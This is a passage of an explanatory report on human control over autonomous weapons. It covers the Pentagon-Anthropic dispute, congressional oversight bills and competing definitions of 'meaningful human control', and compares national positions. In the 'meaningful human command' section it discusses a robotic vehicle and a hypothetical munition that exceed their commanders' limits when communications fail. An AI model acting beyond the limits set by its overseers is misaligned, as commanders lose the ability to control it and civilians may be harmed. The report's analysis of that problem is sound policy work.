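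Anthropic's second argument was that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". That is a reason not to force a company to sell something, but it does not justify letting the company's values govern the armed forces. A company's refusal also protects very little, because a military that cannot get one model on its preferred terms can buy another.

A third view is that Congress should decide, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic. Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) reported on a letter arguing that Americans should not need a private company as their last line of defense, because "That is Congress's job." The letter asked congressional committees to summon Hegseth and to obtain documents from the Pentagon and four AI companies. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) similarly treats the dispute as a question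 of who sets the guardrails. Congress seems the best choice because it is elected and can set a limit that neither a defense secretary nor a supplier could remove.

The White House sided with the Pentagon in NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may make exceptions for up to a year. It is sensible to stop a supplier from switching off a missile defense system, but the same clause makes it harder for suppliers to insist on any limit that the Pentagon has not chosen for itself.

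### What Congress already requires

Congress has so far asked to know about changes to the directive and has left the content to the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service lists three duties, each from an annual defense authorization act:

- The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, with a description and the reasons.
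- The 2025 act requires a comprehensive report each year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive.

If the Pentagon has issued its update without telling the public, the committees should therefore still hear about it. These provisions do not let them veto the change, but they can respond with a new law or withhold money. The duty to report waivers may also have a gap. If the Barrier Removal Board used its own powers to excuse a weapon from a requirement, the Pentagon might argue that this was not a waiver "under" the directive.

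Individual members of Congress have less power. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed NSPM-11. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent weapons from attacking American troops and what would protect civilians in countries that host US forces. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organization for autonomous weapons, has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

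Gallego warned in his letter that a government might close its airfields or airspace to US forces if an American weapon killed its citizens in an accident. An enemy could try to cause such an accident by fooling a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. The United States could then lose more military power by shortening the test program than it gained from the weapon. Gallego did not show that any adversary has planned this, but he asked the Pentagon whether it had looked into the possibility.

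He wanted answers by 26 June. When NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter, he had not heard back.

### The Senate's bill for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed turning much of the directive into law. It finished its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027 on 10 June, five days after Trump ordered the update. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require the Pentagon to ensure appropriate levels of human judgment, and would require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

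The first of these requirements goes a little further than the directive, which only requires designers to make judgment possible. NOTUS points out that the bill does not explain what that judgment involves, so it would write the directive's main weakness into law. "Ultimate human responsibility" may add little, because a commander could be responsible for everything a weapon does without having had a chance to stop it.

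The more specific provisions could matter more. Under the draft, covered systems must:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an engagement
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The directive has no general requirement that an operator be able to supervise an autonomous weapon. If lawyers read the new requirement strictly, it could exclude a munition that searches alone after jamming cuts its link, but under a looser reading a weapon would comply if an operator could supervise it whenever the link worked. The records would help investigators work out whether a person or a machine chose a target, though they would help less with a munition that destroys itself before transmitting them.

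The draft would also write the senior review into law, ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It assigns an important part of the testing to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose funding would fall by two-thirds under the Pentagon's latest budget request. If the office takes on more work with that much less money, approvals could easily go through without anyone properly checking them.

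The committee's draft also largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urges it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The regulatory text mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and takes substantial parts from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted this language into the base text, so some legal limit has support in both parties.

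Other Democrats have proposed stricter rules. According to MeriTalk, Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to conduct lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorization. A bill from Adam Schiff would give a designated human commander final authority over any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons. Slotkin's bill would probably rule out drones that choose their own targets, unless authorizing a whole mission counted as authorizing each strike. Schiff's could allow such drones if the commander may exercise that authority before launch.

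MeriTalk also reports that the Congressional Research Service listed waiting for the courts to rule on the Anthropic dispute as an option. The court cases would be a poor reason to delay a law on weapons, because they concern how the government treats a supplier.

A better argument against legislation is that technology changes quickly. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date within six months. The Pentagon can revise a directive much faster than Congress can amend a statute. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, said he was not very worried about the new update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought it would be useful for Congress to write into law that people have a central role in decisions about force. The two positions are reasonably compatible, because Congress could set the basic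 requirement in law, which should not need to change every six months, and leave the test procedures to the Pentagon.

In June, the full Senate had not yet taken up the bill, which would also create the committee's robot warfare command. The bill had probably not become law by 30 November, because the Pentagon memo that Vincent obtained still allowed for the possibility that Congress would not legislate on such a command.

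### What the public can find out

The 2023 directive is public and lists who has to approve a weapon, but far less is public about what happens when those officials meet. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and to which weapons. The department has not published a count of reviews, approvals, refusals or waivers.

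This silence is weak evidence about whether the officials have reviewed any weapons. They may have reviewed several in secret, or none, because the services build weapons that are semi-autonomous or exempt. Many refusals would suggest that the review is effective in enforcing human supervision, while no refusals might mean that the review had never been tested.

The new reports to Congress should reveal more, but they go to the committees, and the Congressional Research Service mentions no duty to publish them. Agencies report the exceptions they make for AI suppliers under NSPM-11 to two of the president's assistants. The government has good reasons to hide a weapon's range, its sensors and the decoys that fool it. A yearly count of reviews, refusals and waivers would let people outside the government judge whether the rule has ever stopped anything, without revealing those details.

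## What does "meaningful human control" mean?

Human Rights Watch and many other critics of the US rule would rather require "meaningful human control" over weapons, which sounds stricter than the rule's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Even supporters of the phrase have not agreed on what it requires, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. One definition would rule out most missiles because nobody can call them back, while another could allow a weapon to search for targets for hours with nobody watching.

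### A phrase from 2013

The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013, in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. The group was responding to two British government positions that were hard to reconcile. A defense minister, Lord Astor, had just promised the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control". But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had written that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an uncrewed aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without human approval. The ministry thought this would be entirely legal if the aircraft's control system assessed the legal principles properly.

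Both positions could be true if "human control" meant very little. Somebody always sets some part of a weapon's mission, so a government could claim human control over any weapon at all. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to exclude such claims, and asked for control over "individual attacks". It listed three requirements:

- Information. The operator and the planners need adequate knowledge of the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and the reason for suggesting each object as a target.
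- Action. A person has to start the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the results.

One attack may include several targets. But the group Article 36 believed that people lose meaningful control when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. It wanted Britain to adopt this standard, define it in detail and support a treaty against weapons that could not meet it.

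Others soon adopted the phrase but dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in 2014 that the shortened phrase could refer to control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. Having one of these kinds of control does not guarantee having the others. For example, a crew that can steer a drone and call it home controls the drone, but the crew has little control over the attack if it does not know who is inside the target building.

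Article 36 (2016) later expanded its list to four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users. The users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon and the place. People must make a timely decision to act and be able to intervene in time. Accountability should extend beyond the commander to those who produce and maintain the weapon. The group also explained why it cares about the word "attack". The law of war requires a legal judgment about each attack, and autonomous weapons make it tempting for a commander to treat a week of strikes across a province as one attack, which would need only one such judgment.

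### Informed decisions and tested weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, worked in the other direction. They looked at weapons that militaries already use without much controversy and asked what kind of control people have over them. A fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. A pilot who bombs a planned target may have had no part in choosing it. Horowitz and Scharre concluded that meaningful human control has three components:

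1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

The first component excludes a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, without deciding anything. The second component requires enough information, but not complete information. On this point Horowitz and Scharre were responding to a much stricter definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that wants limits on military robots. In 2014 the committee had said that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre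 considered this unrealistic.

Their own definition therefore does not require that anyone be able to stop the weapon. It is realistic about how militaries fight, but existing weapons will almost inevitably satisfy a definition drawn from them. The definition is also close to the Pentagon's rule, unsurprisingly, since they each worked on a version of that rule.

Horowitz and Scharre did not settle whether the person in control should be the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the one who orders a particular attack, or someone else. They also did not take a side on whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or only a way of complying with existing ones. If it is new, a weapon that met every existing requirement could still be illegal.

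### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. The paper treats an autonomous weapon as part of its users' decision process and derives two conditions for meaningful human control.

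The tracking condition requires the whole system, meaning the weapon and the people and procedures around it, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The system must detect the relevant facts and act on them as those reasons demand. If the presence of children is a reason not to attack, the system must detect children when they are present, not report them when they are absent, and hold its fire when it detects them.

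To meet this condition, a system must respond correctly when circumstances change, so a good record is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. A weapon could similarly pass all its trials by detecting sand if every enemy tank in them happened to stand on sand.

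The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know that a weapon confuses ambulances with army trucks but assume the commander will allow for it. The commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. No one person meets both requirements, so the condition is not satisfied.

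Neither condition requires a person to be near the weapon or to act just before it fires. A drunk driver who is too impaired to avoid a crash is still responsible for it, because the driver chose to drink beforehand. A commander could likewise be responsible for a strike because of a decision made hours earlier.

Under this theory, a person can have meaningful control of a weapon and still use it wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control because the weapon does what the commander wants, and that control makes the commander plainly guilty. The theory's weak point is the word "relevant", because somebody still has to decide whose reasons count, which of those reasons count, and how reliably the weapon must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may disagree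 about whether a particular weapon meets it. They also describe both conditions as necessary, so a weapon that fails either one is not under meaningful human control, but meeting both does not quite prove that it is.

### Limits on the weapon and decisions before launch

A military planner would probably find Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, easier to use. They wrote it for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. In their view, the core problem is that the weapon's surroundings trigger it, so its user does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. They recommend combining three types of measure:

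- limits on the weapon's use, such as the kind of target, the task, the time, the area and the effects, along with fail-safes and a way to deactivate it
- control over the environment, by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out
- human–machine interaction that lets the user supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

Legally, the user needs reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and must be able to limit them as the law requires. Ethics may require more, especially if the weapon targets people. The measures do not depend on any particular technology, so they can apply to simple or sophisticated weapons. They also let planners compensate for weakness in one measure by making another stricter. For example, a munition that nobody can recall is less worrying if it flies for five minutes over an empty firing range. But planners can abuse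 this flexibility by counting a nominal veto as supervision and using it to justify relaxing the other limits.

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied how militaries choose targets, argued in work published in 2018 and 2019 that control is spread across the whole targeting process. Commanders set objectives, analysts study possible targets, lawyers and weapons specialists assess the planned strike, and a crew then carries it out. The pilot who drops the bomb may know little about the target, yet few people would say the strike was out of human control. On this account, we should judge human control by the process as a whole rather than by the last person in it.

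This describes modern air war well, but when many people each contribute a small part, there may be nobody who fully understands the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven raise this problem with a related argument by Roorda, that NATO's targeting procedures could keep an autonomous weapon under control even with no operator involved in the engagement. They agree that control can be exercised from a distance, but doubt that existing procedures would be enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon could comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could switch it off at once. Commanders may be unable to make these judgments even if an official procedure requires them to.

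### Control, judgment and command

People often use control, judgment, oversight, involvement and command as if they meant the same thing. The differences matter once a government has to write a rule:

- Involvement is any part in the process, from designing the software to pressing a button.
- Oversight is watching the weapon work, with some power to step in.
- Judgment is weighing the facts and deciding what should happen.
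- Control is the ability to make the weapon's behavior follow that decision.
- Command is the authority to give orders, together with responsibility for the outcome.

A commander who judges an attack carefully and then launches a missile that veers off course has exercised judgment without control. A general who is asleep still has command of an artillery battery but is not overseeing it.

The United States prefers "judgment" to "control". The 2018 US paper for the Geneva talks suggests a reason when it describes an operator who approves strikes by reflex. Such a person could control every function of the weapon and still exercise almost no judgment. A wish for flexibility is a weaker explanation. Just Security notes that the US mission to the UN called the standard deliberately vague in 2016, but flexibility explains the word "appropriate" better than "judgment", since a government could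 just as easily ask for appropriate levels of control.

The word "judgment" also suits American weapons. A captain who switches on a Phalanx gun has judged that the ship needs it, but does not control each shot. Critics might argue that a rule requiring control means somebody must be able to steer or stop every weapon. The Pentagon probably prefers "judgment" partly for this reason, although the paper's objection would be sound even if that were not so.

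The disadvantage of "judgment" is that a commander can finish judging before launch, whereas "control" implies that someone can still affect the result. UNIDIR, as quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, called judgment the "more passive" word and considered control more precise. Both sides' objections are sound. A person can control a weapon without judging whether to use it, or make that judgment without being able to affect the result, so a rule would ideally require both. The expert group in Geneva has moved toward combining them, with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

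### The proposal for "meaningful human command"

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that militaries replace control with command. It starts from Australian military doctrine, in which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions, and leads. Control is narrower authority over part of what subordinates do to carry out orders. Many Western armies practice "mission command", in which a commander explains the purpose and limits of a mission and lets the subordinate decide how to carry it out. Under the paper's proposal, the subordinate could be a machine.

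They borrowed the term from a 2023 paper by Devitt, which proposed a different mechanism called "advance control directives". These are modeled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would authorize certain actions in advance for certain situations.

There is a good military case for the idea, because communications can be jammed and forces need to act quickly. Commanders also already trust people they cannot see to act within their orders.

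But the example Hepworth and colleagues use to support the proposal is a poor test of it. They imagine a robotic vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to a hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which fails, and takes the detour anyway. The commander later approves this but notes that the vehicle has exceeded its risk threshold.

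Most of us would forgive an ambulance that exceeded its orders to complete its mission, but a weapon that did so would be close to what people fear. Suppose a commander tells a munition to destroy a missile launcher in one valley and to ask before leaving that valley. The launcher drives into the next valley, where there is a village, and the radio fails. A munition that behaved like the ambulance would follow, because destroying the launcher was the purpose of the mission. Directive 3000.09 would require it to break off the pursuit.

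The proposal also depends on the machine understanding what the commander wants. Hepworth and colleagues say this is possible in a "functional" sense, but concede that researchers studying shared understanding between people and robots have "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined" the machines' understanding. An officer who lets a subordinate interpret an order relies on years of common training and on the threat of court martial if the subordinate does wrong. A machine has no such stake in the result. Hepworth and colleagues say that people stay accountable, but they place accountability in the military unit as a whole, which makes it harder to identify who answers for a particular death.

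Some of their arguments against meaningful human control depend on defining it strictly, as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Horowitz and Scharre do not require that, and neither do Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. A commander who sets firm limits, understands the weapon and launches it without a radio link could satisfy either definition, so the military would not need a new term to permit such a launch.

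*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about similar machines. It examines AI agents built on large language models that combine battlefield data and help manage operations. If a commander tells an agent to keep control of the air over a sector, it might set its own intermediate goals and reorder them when a new aircraft appears on radar, without waiting for anyone. Davidovic argues that this initiative and the agent's freedom to interpret orders and evidence make it useful, but also leave human judgment with too little effect. Generals have always relied on staff officers to interpret and filter information too, but a general can question a staff officer about what was left out and hold the officer responsible for it.

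### Four test cases

Four simple cases bring out how much the definitions differ:

- An operator approves every target that software puts on a screen, without reading anything about it.
- A ship in the open sea switches on a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. The crew can turn it off.
- Soldiers bury an anti-vehicle mine in a road and leave. It explodes under any heavy vehicle.
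- A commander sends a munition to search an empty desert for enemy radars and attack any it finds. Nobody can contact it after launch.

None of these writers works through all four cases, so most of the answers below come from applying their conditions to the ones they did not discuss.

| Is it under meaningful control? | Unread approval | Ship's gun | Mine | Radar hunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over individual attacks (Article 36) | No | Yes, for a limited time and place | No, unless it soon disarms itself | Only if the search counts as one attack |
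| Informed decisions, information and testing | No | Yes | Yes, while soldiers can foresee what will pass | Yes |
| Tracking and tracing | Possibly, if the software is good and someone answers for it | Yes, if it can recognize friendly aircraft | No, unless civilians cannot reach it | Yes, until the facts change |
| SIPRI and Red Cross measures | No, unless the other limits are very strict | Yes | No, unless fenced and short-lived | Probably |
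| Control across the targeting process | Only if others checked the targets | Yes | Depends on the planning | Yes, if planners studied the area |
| Human command | Possibly, if a commander set the limits | Hardly applies | Does not apply | Hardly applies |

One of Article 36's two premises for meaningful human control is that a person who simply presses "fire" on a computer's suggestion, without understanding, does not have control. The answer is less certain in accounts that look beyond the operator, because it depends on what other people did beforehand. If analysts and lawyers examined each target the day before, the operator resembles a pilot who bombs a planned target, and the attack is under control even though the final click adds nothing. If the software produced the list that morning and nobody has examined it, there is no control under Ekelhof's approach either.

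Software that responded reliably to the relevant moral reasons, and a commander who understood it well, could in principle satisfy tracking and tracing even then. This seems logically right, but it sets a very high standard for the software. It also means that the approval step gives false reassurance, and that the military should judge the weapon as if nobody were approving its targets.

The ship's gun meets almost all the definitions. Its targets have nobody aboard, there are few civilians around, and the crew can switch it off. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with automatic defenses of this kind, which people control by setting the rules, deciding when to activate the systems and watching them work. Article 36 acknowledged in 2013 that people defend such guns as lawful on the grounds that the crew understands the sensors and controls where and how long the guns operate,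 but it complained that British doctrine set no limits on area or duration. Because the definitions apply to how a weapon is used, the same gun would be less likely to meet them if a crew left it on for a month in a strait full of airliners and fishing boats.

The accounts differ more sharply over the mine. Suppose engineers lay it on a road that civilians have abandoned, an hour before an enemy tank column is due. They understand exactly how the mine works and have made an informed decision to use it, which is what Horowitz and Scharre require. A month later the front has moved, buses use the road again, and the engineers' information, which was good for the first day, is useless. Article 36's general point that longer operation means less control applies strongly here.

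The mine also fails the tracking condition from the start, because it reacts to any heavy vehicle regardless of who is inside. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow people to make up for a machine's limits by changing its surroundings, and suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. A guarded fence around a minefield would work in the same way. A mine is highly predictable and still fails the condition, so predictability alone does not give people control.

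The radar hunter is the case that matters most for current policy, because militaries want weapons that keep working under jamming. The empty desert makes the search area much easier to understand. Article 36 accepts that people may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land, and the same reasoning applies to a desert. But if the search box grows from 10 kilometers on each side to 100, planners have a hundred times as much ground to check for a herders' camp or a civilian airport's radar.

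If the munition attacks one radar and destroys itself, a commander can reasonably call the mission one attack. If ten munitions strike ten radars over six hours, Article 36 would probably want a separate judgment for at least some of the strikes, whereas Horowitz and Scharre could accept the original decision as sufficient. If a ceasefire began in the second hour, the remaining munitions could no longer respond to the commander's reasons, so they would fail the tracking condition even though everyone had made a well-informed decision at launch.

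Human command applies least to simple weapons such as mines and radar-seeking munitions. Hepworth and colleagues require a machine that can interpret a commander's intent and make plans, and a mine can do neither. A radar-seeking munition might follow instructions about time and area, but this doesn't require it to interpret intent or make plans. The concept is meant for more capable machines, so it cannot replace a standard that also has to cover simple ones.

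### Is the phrase too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, meaningful human control could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Worse, governments might think they had agreed when they had not. Two diplomats can both vote for the phrase when one has the ship's gun in mind and the other is thinking of an operator who studies each target.

Article 36 replied that critics of the word "meaningful" are missing the point, because states would still have to say which elements of control they consider necessary if the word were "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient". This is a good answer to the United States in particular, whose own standard is at least as vague. A legal rule can also work despite being vague. The law of war forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number, and commanders still have to apply it.

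The reply works only if states define the elements. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, proposes testing weapons for time, geography and discernment. Such a test would help with the mine and the radar hunter, since a government could set a maximum search time and area for each type of weapon. It would help less with the unread approval, where the weapon may operate within tight limits but the person is the problem. Most of the definitions agree about the ship's gun in open water, so the phrase has some settled meaning. They differ on weapons that people prepare carefully and then cannot reach, and a treaty would need its most precise wording for those weapons.

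### Would it forbid weapons long in use?

Horowitz and Scharre also object that a strict definition would outlaw weapons that almost nobody considers a problem. If every attacker had to have full awareness of the target area and a way to stop the attack, armies would have to give up most artillery, many missiles and even slings. Governments would not accept such a rule. It would also miss what is new about autonomous weapons, because it would prohibit a thrown rock for the same reason as a drone that picks its own targets.

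This defeats the definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, at least as a rule for all weapons, but not Article 36's original definition. Article 36 asked for "adequate" information, which Horowitz and Scharre considered the better approach. Its original list did not require the ability to abort an attack, and the 2016 version says only that a system operating for longer may need some capacity for timely intervention.

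Long use alone is also a weak defense of a weapon. Armies used anti-personnel mines for decades before many countries banned them, and a useful standard must be able to condemn weapons that already exist.

Supporters of a stricter rule could also limit it to weapons that choose a target after launch. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, but they have already decided where it will land, and it usually lands within a minute or two. A munition that searches for six hours finds its target only after the commander's last decision. The case for requiring a way to stop a strike grows stronger as more time passes between the last human decision and the strike.

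## What do other governments require, and what have states agreed together?

Other governments also want more autonomy in their armed forces while promising to keep people involved. Their published rules are mostly shorter and less specific than the US directive, and governments disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. The definition often matters more than the promise, because a government that defines the term narrowly enough can renounce autonomous weapons and still field almost any weapon it wants.

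### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. Britain considers weapons without such involvement unacceptable, but it is hard to think of a weapon this rules out, since somebody nearly always sets some limits. Article 36 made a similar criticism of British policy in 2013.

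Earlier British doctrine, from 2017, defined an autonomous system even more narrowly, as one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction". No weapon of the time could do this, so ministers could truthfully say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt a workable definition, and the government declined.

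JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), turns the 2022 policy's ethical principles into procedures for everyone in the ministry who develops or uses AI. Each major part of the organization must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the more serious ones upward. How senior the approver must be depends on the assessed risk rather than the type of weapon, so a dangerous targeting program could need senior approval even if the US directive would not treat it as a weapon. This approach also relies more on the judgment of the assessors, who may want their project to go ahead.

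Britain is planning for many more uncrewed systems. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed that crewed vehicles make up 20% of the army's equipment, reusable uncrewed systems 40%, and expendable ones such as shells, missiles and one-way drones the other 40%. Like the American spending figures, these proportions don't show how many of the weapons would choose their own targets.

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021. The most relevant one, "governability", calls for appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It resembles one of the Pentagon's AI principles. The NATO principles do not ban any weapon, and NATO has little power to enforce them because its members own most of the weapons and write their own rules. NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, keeping the principles and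 urging members to adopt AI faster.

### France's line between full and partial autonomy

France renounces "fully" autonomous lethal weapons and permits "partially" autonomous ones. Florence Parly, then defense minister, said in April 2019 that France would not leave life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and beyond all human control. In April 2021 the ministry's advisory ethics committee explained how it would distinguish the two kinds of weapon.

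The committee defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation, including its rules for engaging targets, beyond the framework people set for it. Such a weapon can also act without a commander having assessed the situation. The committee advised against ever using one, for ethical, legal and military reasons.

In French terms, a partially autonomous weapon carries out tasks a commander assigns, which can include identifying and engaging targets, within limits of time and space and under the commander's responsibility. A munition that spends an hour hunting for tanks in one valley, with nobody watching, could therefore be partially autonomous. The Pentagon would call the same munition autonomous and, in most cases, require senior review. A French promise never to use fully autonomous weapons therefore rules out much less than an American reader would probably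 assume.

The French distinction still has some value because it requires a commander to assess the situation before each use and bars a weapon's software from extending the mission. A munition would not be allowed to follow a missile launcher into the next valley just because its mission was to destroy the launcher.

### How China can support a ban that covers almost nothing

In April 2018 China told the Geneva talks that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners welcomed the announcement, although China made clear that the ban would not cover development. A Chinese working paper from the same month then listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

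1. The weapon carries a lethal payload.
2. No person intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Read literally, the list covers only weapons with all five characteristics, so each one narrows the category. Israel's Harpy drone has the first two, but it lacks the fourth because it attacks only radars, and the fifth because it doesn't learn in flight. Russia's V2U would fall outside the category if its software stayed fixed after launch. A manufacturer could exclude any other weapon by adding an off switch.

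A weapon with all five characteristics would be of little use to an army, because it might turn on the soldiers who launched it. The fourth characteristic would also make it indiscriminate and therefore already illegal. So China would give up nothing by accepting a ban on such weapons, and the ban would add very little to existing law.

A state can propose a narrow definition in good faith. A broad ban would cover the missile defenses that dozens of countries rely on, and diplomats often start with whatever everyone can condemn. But a state that supports a narrow ban gets credit for restraint without giving up any weapon it has or is likely to want. China's 2019 defense white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, so China expects to need weapons with a good deal of autonomy.

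In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. The unacceptable category kept essentially the old characteristics. Acceptable weapons may have a high degree of autonomy, but they must always remain under human control and comply with the law of war, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The last condition excludes a munition that searches alone after jamming cuts its radio link, because people can no longer suspend it. If that munition attacks only tanks, however, it falls outside the unacceptable category too. China has not explained how it would treat the many weapons that fall between its two categories, including those that militaries now most want.

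### Russia, Israel and Ukraine

In September 2026, at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference, the Russian delegate called human control "an important element" of complying with the law of war, according to an unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate added that states should decide the forms and methods of that control for themselves. Under that approach, a government could count almost anything as control, including the decision to launch.

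Russia's definition is narrow in a different way from China's. In papers for the Geneva talks, Russia has described lethal autonomous weapons as uncrewed technical means "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any operator involvement. Ordnance includes munitions, arguably even loitering ones, so the V2U might fall outside Russia's definition regardless of how it selects targets.

Israel has built weapons with autonomous functions for decades but has not published anything as detailed as Directive 3000.09. It has said at the Geneva talks that people exercise judgment throughout a weapon's life cycle, starting with its development. Like the United States, it prefers the word "judgment" to "control", and it opposes new binding rules. Its position would also allow people to make their last decision well before a strike.

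Ukraine has the most immediate reason to want autonomy, because Russian jamming brings down many of its remotely piloted drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Ukrainian officials have generally said that a person still makes the decision to strike. But they were describing practice at the time, which a country fighting for survival may change quickly.

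| | Wants more autonomy? | Human role | When | What it would prohibit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes, with a large shift to uncrewed systems | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | During the attack, or beforehand by setting limits | Weapons without that involvement |
| NATO | Yes, and faster adoption of AI | Appropriate human-machine interaction, and the ability to deactivate | Development and use | Nothing specific |
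| France | Yes, if partial | A commander assesses the situation and sets the framework | Before each use | Weapons that can change their own rules and act outside command |
| China | Yes | Control, with the ability to suspend the weapon at any time | Throughout | Use of weapons with all five characteristics |
| Russia | Yes, and it sees legal benefits | Control in whatever form the state chooses | Up to the state | Nothing beyond existing law |
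| Israel | Yes | Human judgment | Throughout the life cycle | Nothing beyond existing law |
| Ukraine | Yes, mainly because of jamming | In practice, a person decides to strike | Usually before the drone's final approach | No published category |

Britain, France and Israel allow the last human decision to come before the weapon has found its target, and Russia's position permits this too. China's stated condition is the only one in the table that clearly requires a way to stop the weapon that keeps working until the end. There is little public evidence on whether the Chinese military applies it.

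### The 2019 principles and the American declaration

States in the CCW affirmed eleven guiding principles in 2019. The central one is that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained" (quoted in Work 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). Another is that human-machine interaction should keep the use of autonomous weapons lawful, though it may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life.

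Governments can agree on human responsibility more easily than on human control, because a commander can be responsible for a strike that nobody could have stopped. Every government in the table could therefore accept the principle of responsibility without changing any of its weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* reported that Russia and the United States had already objected to stronger wording, which referred to human control as a critical issue for the talks.

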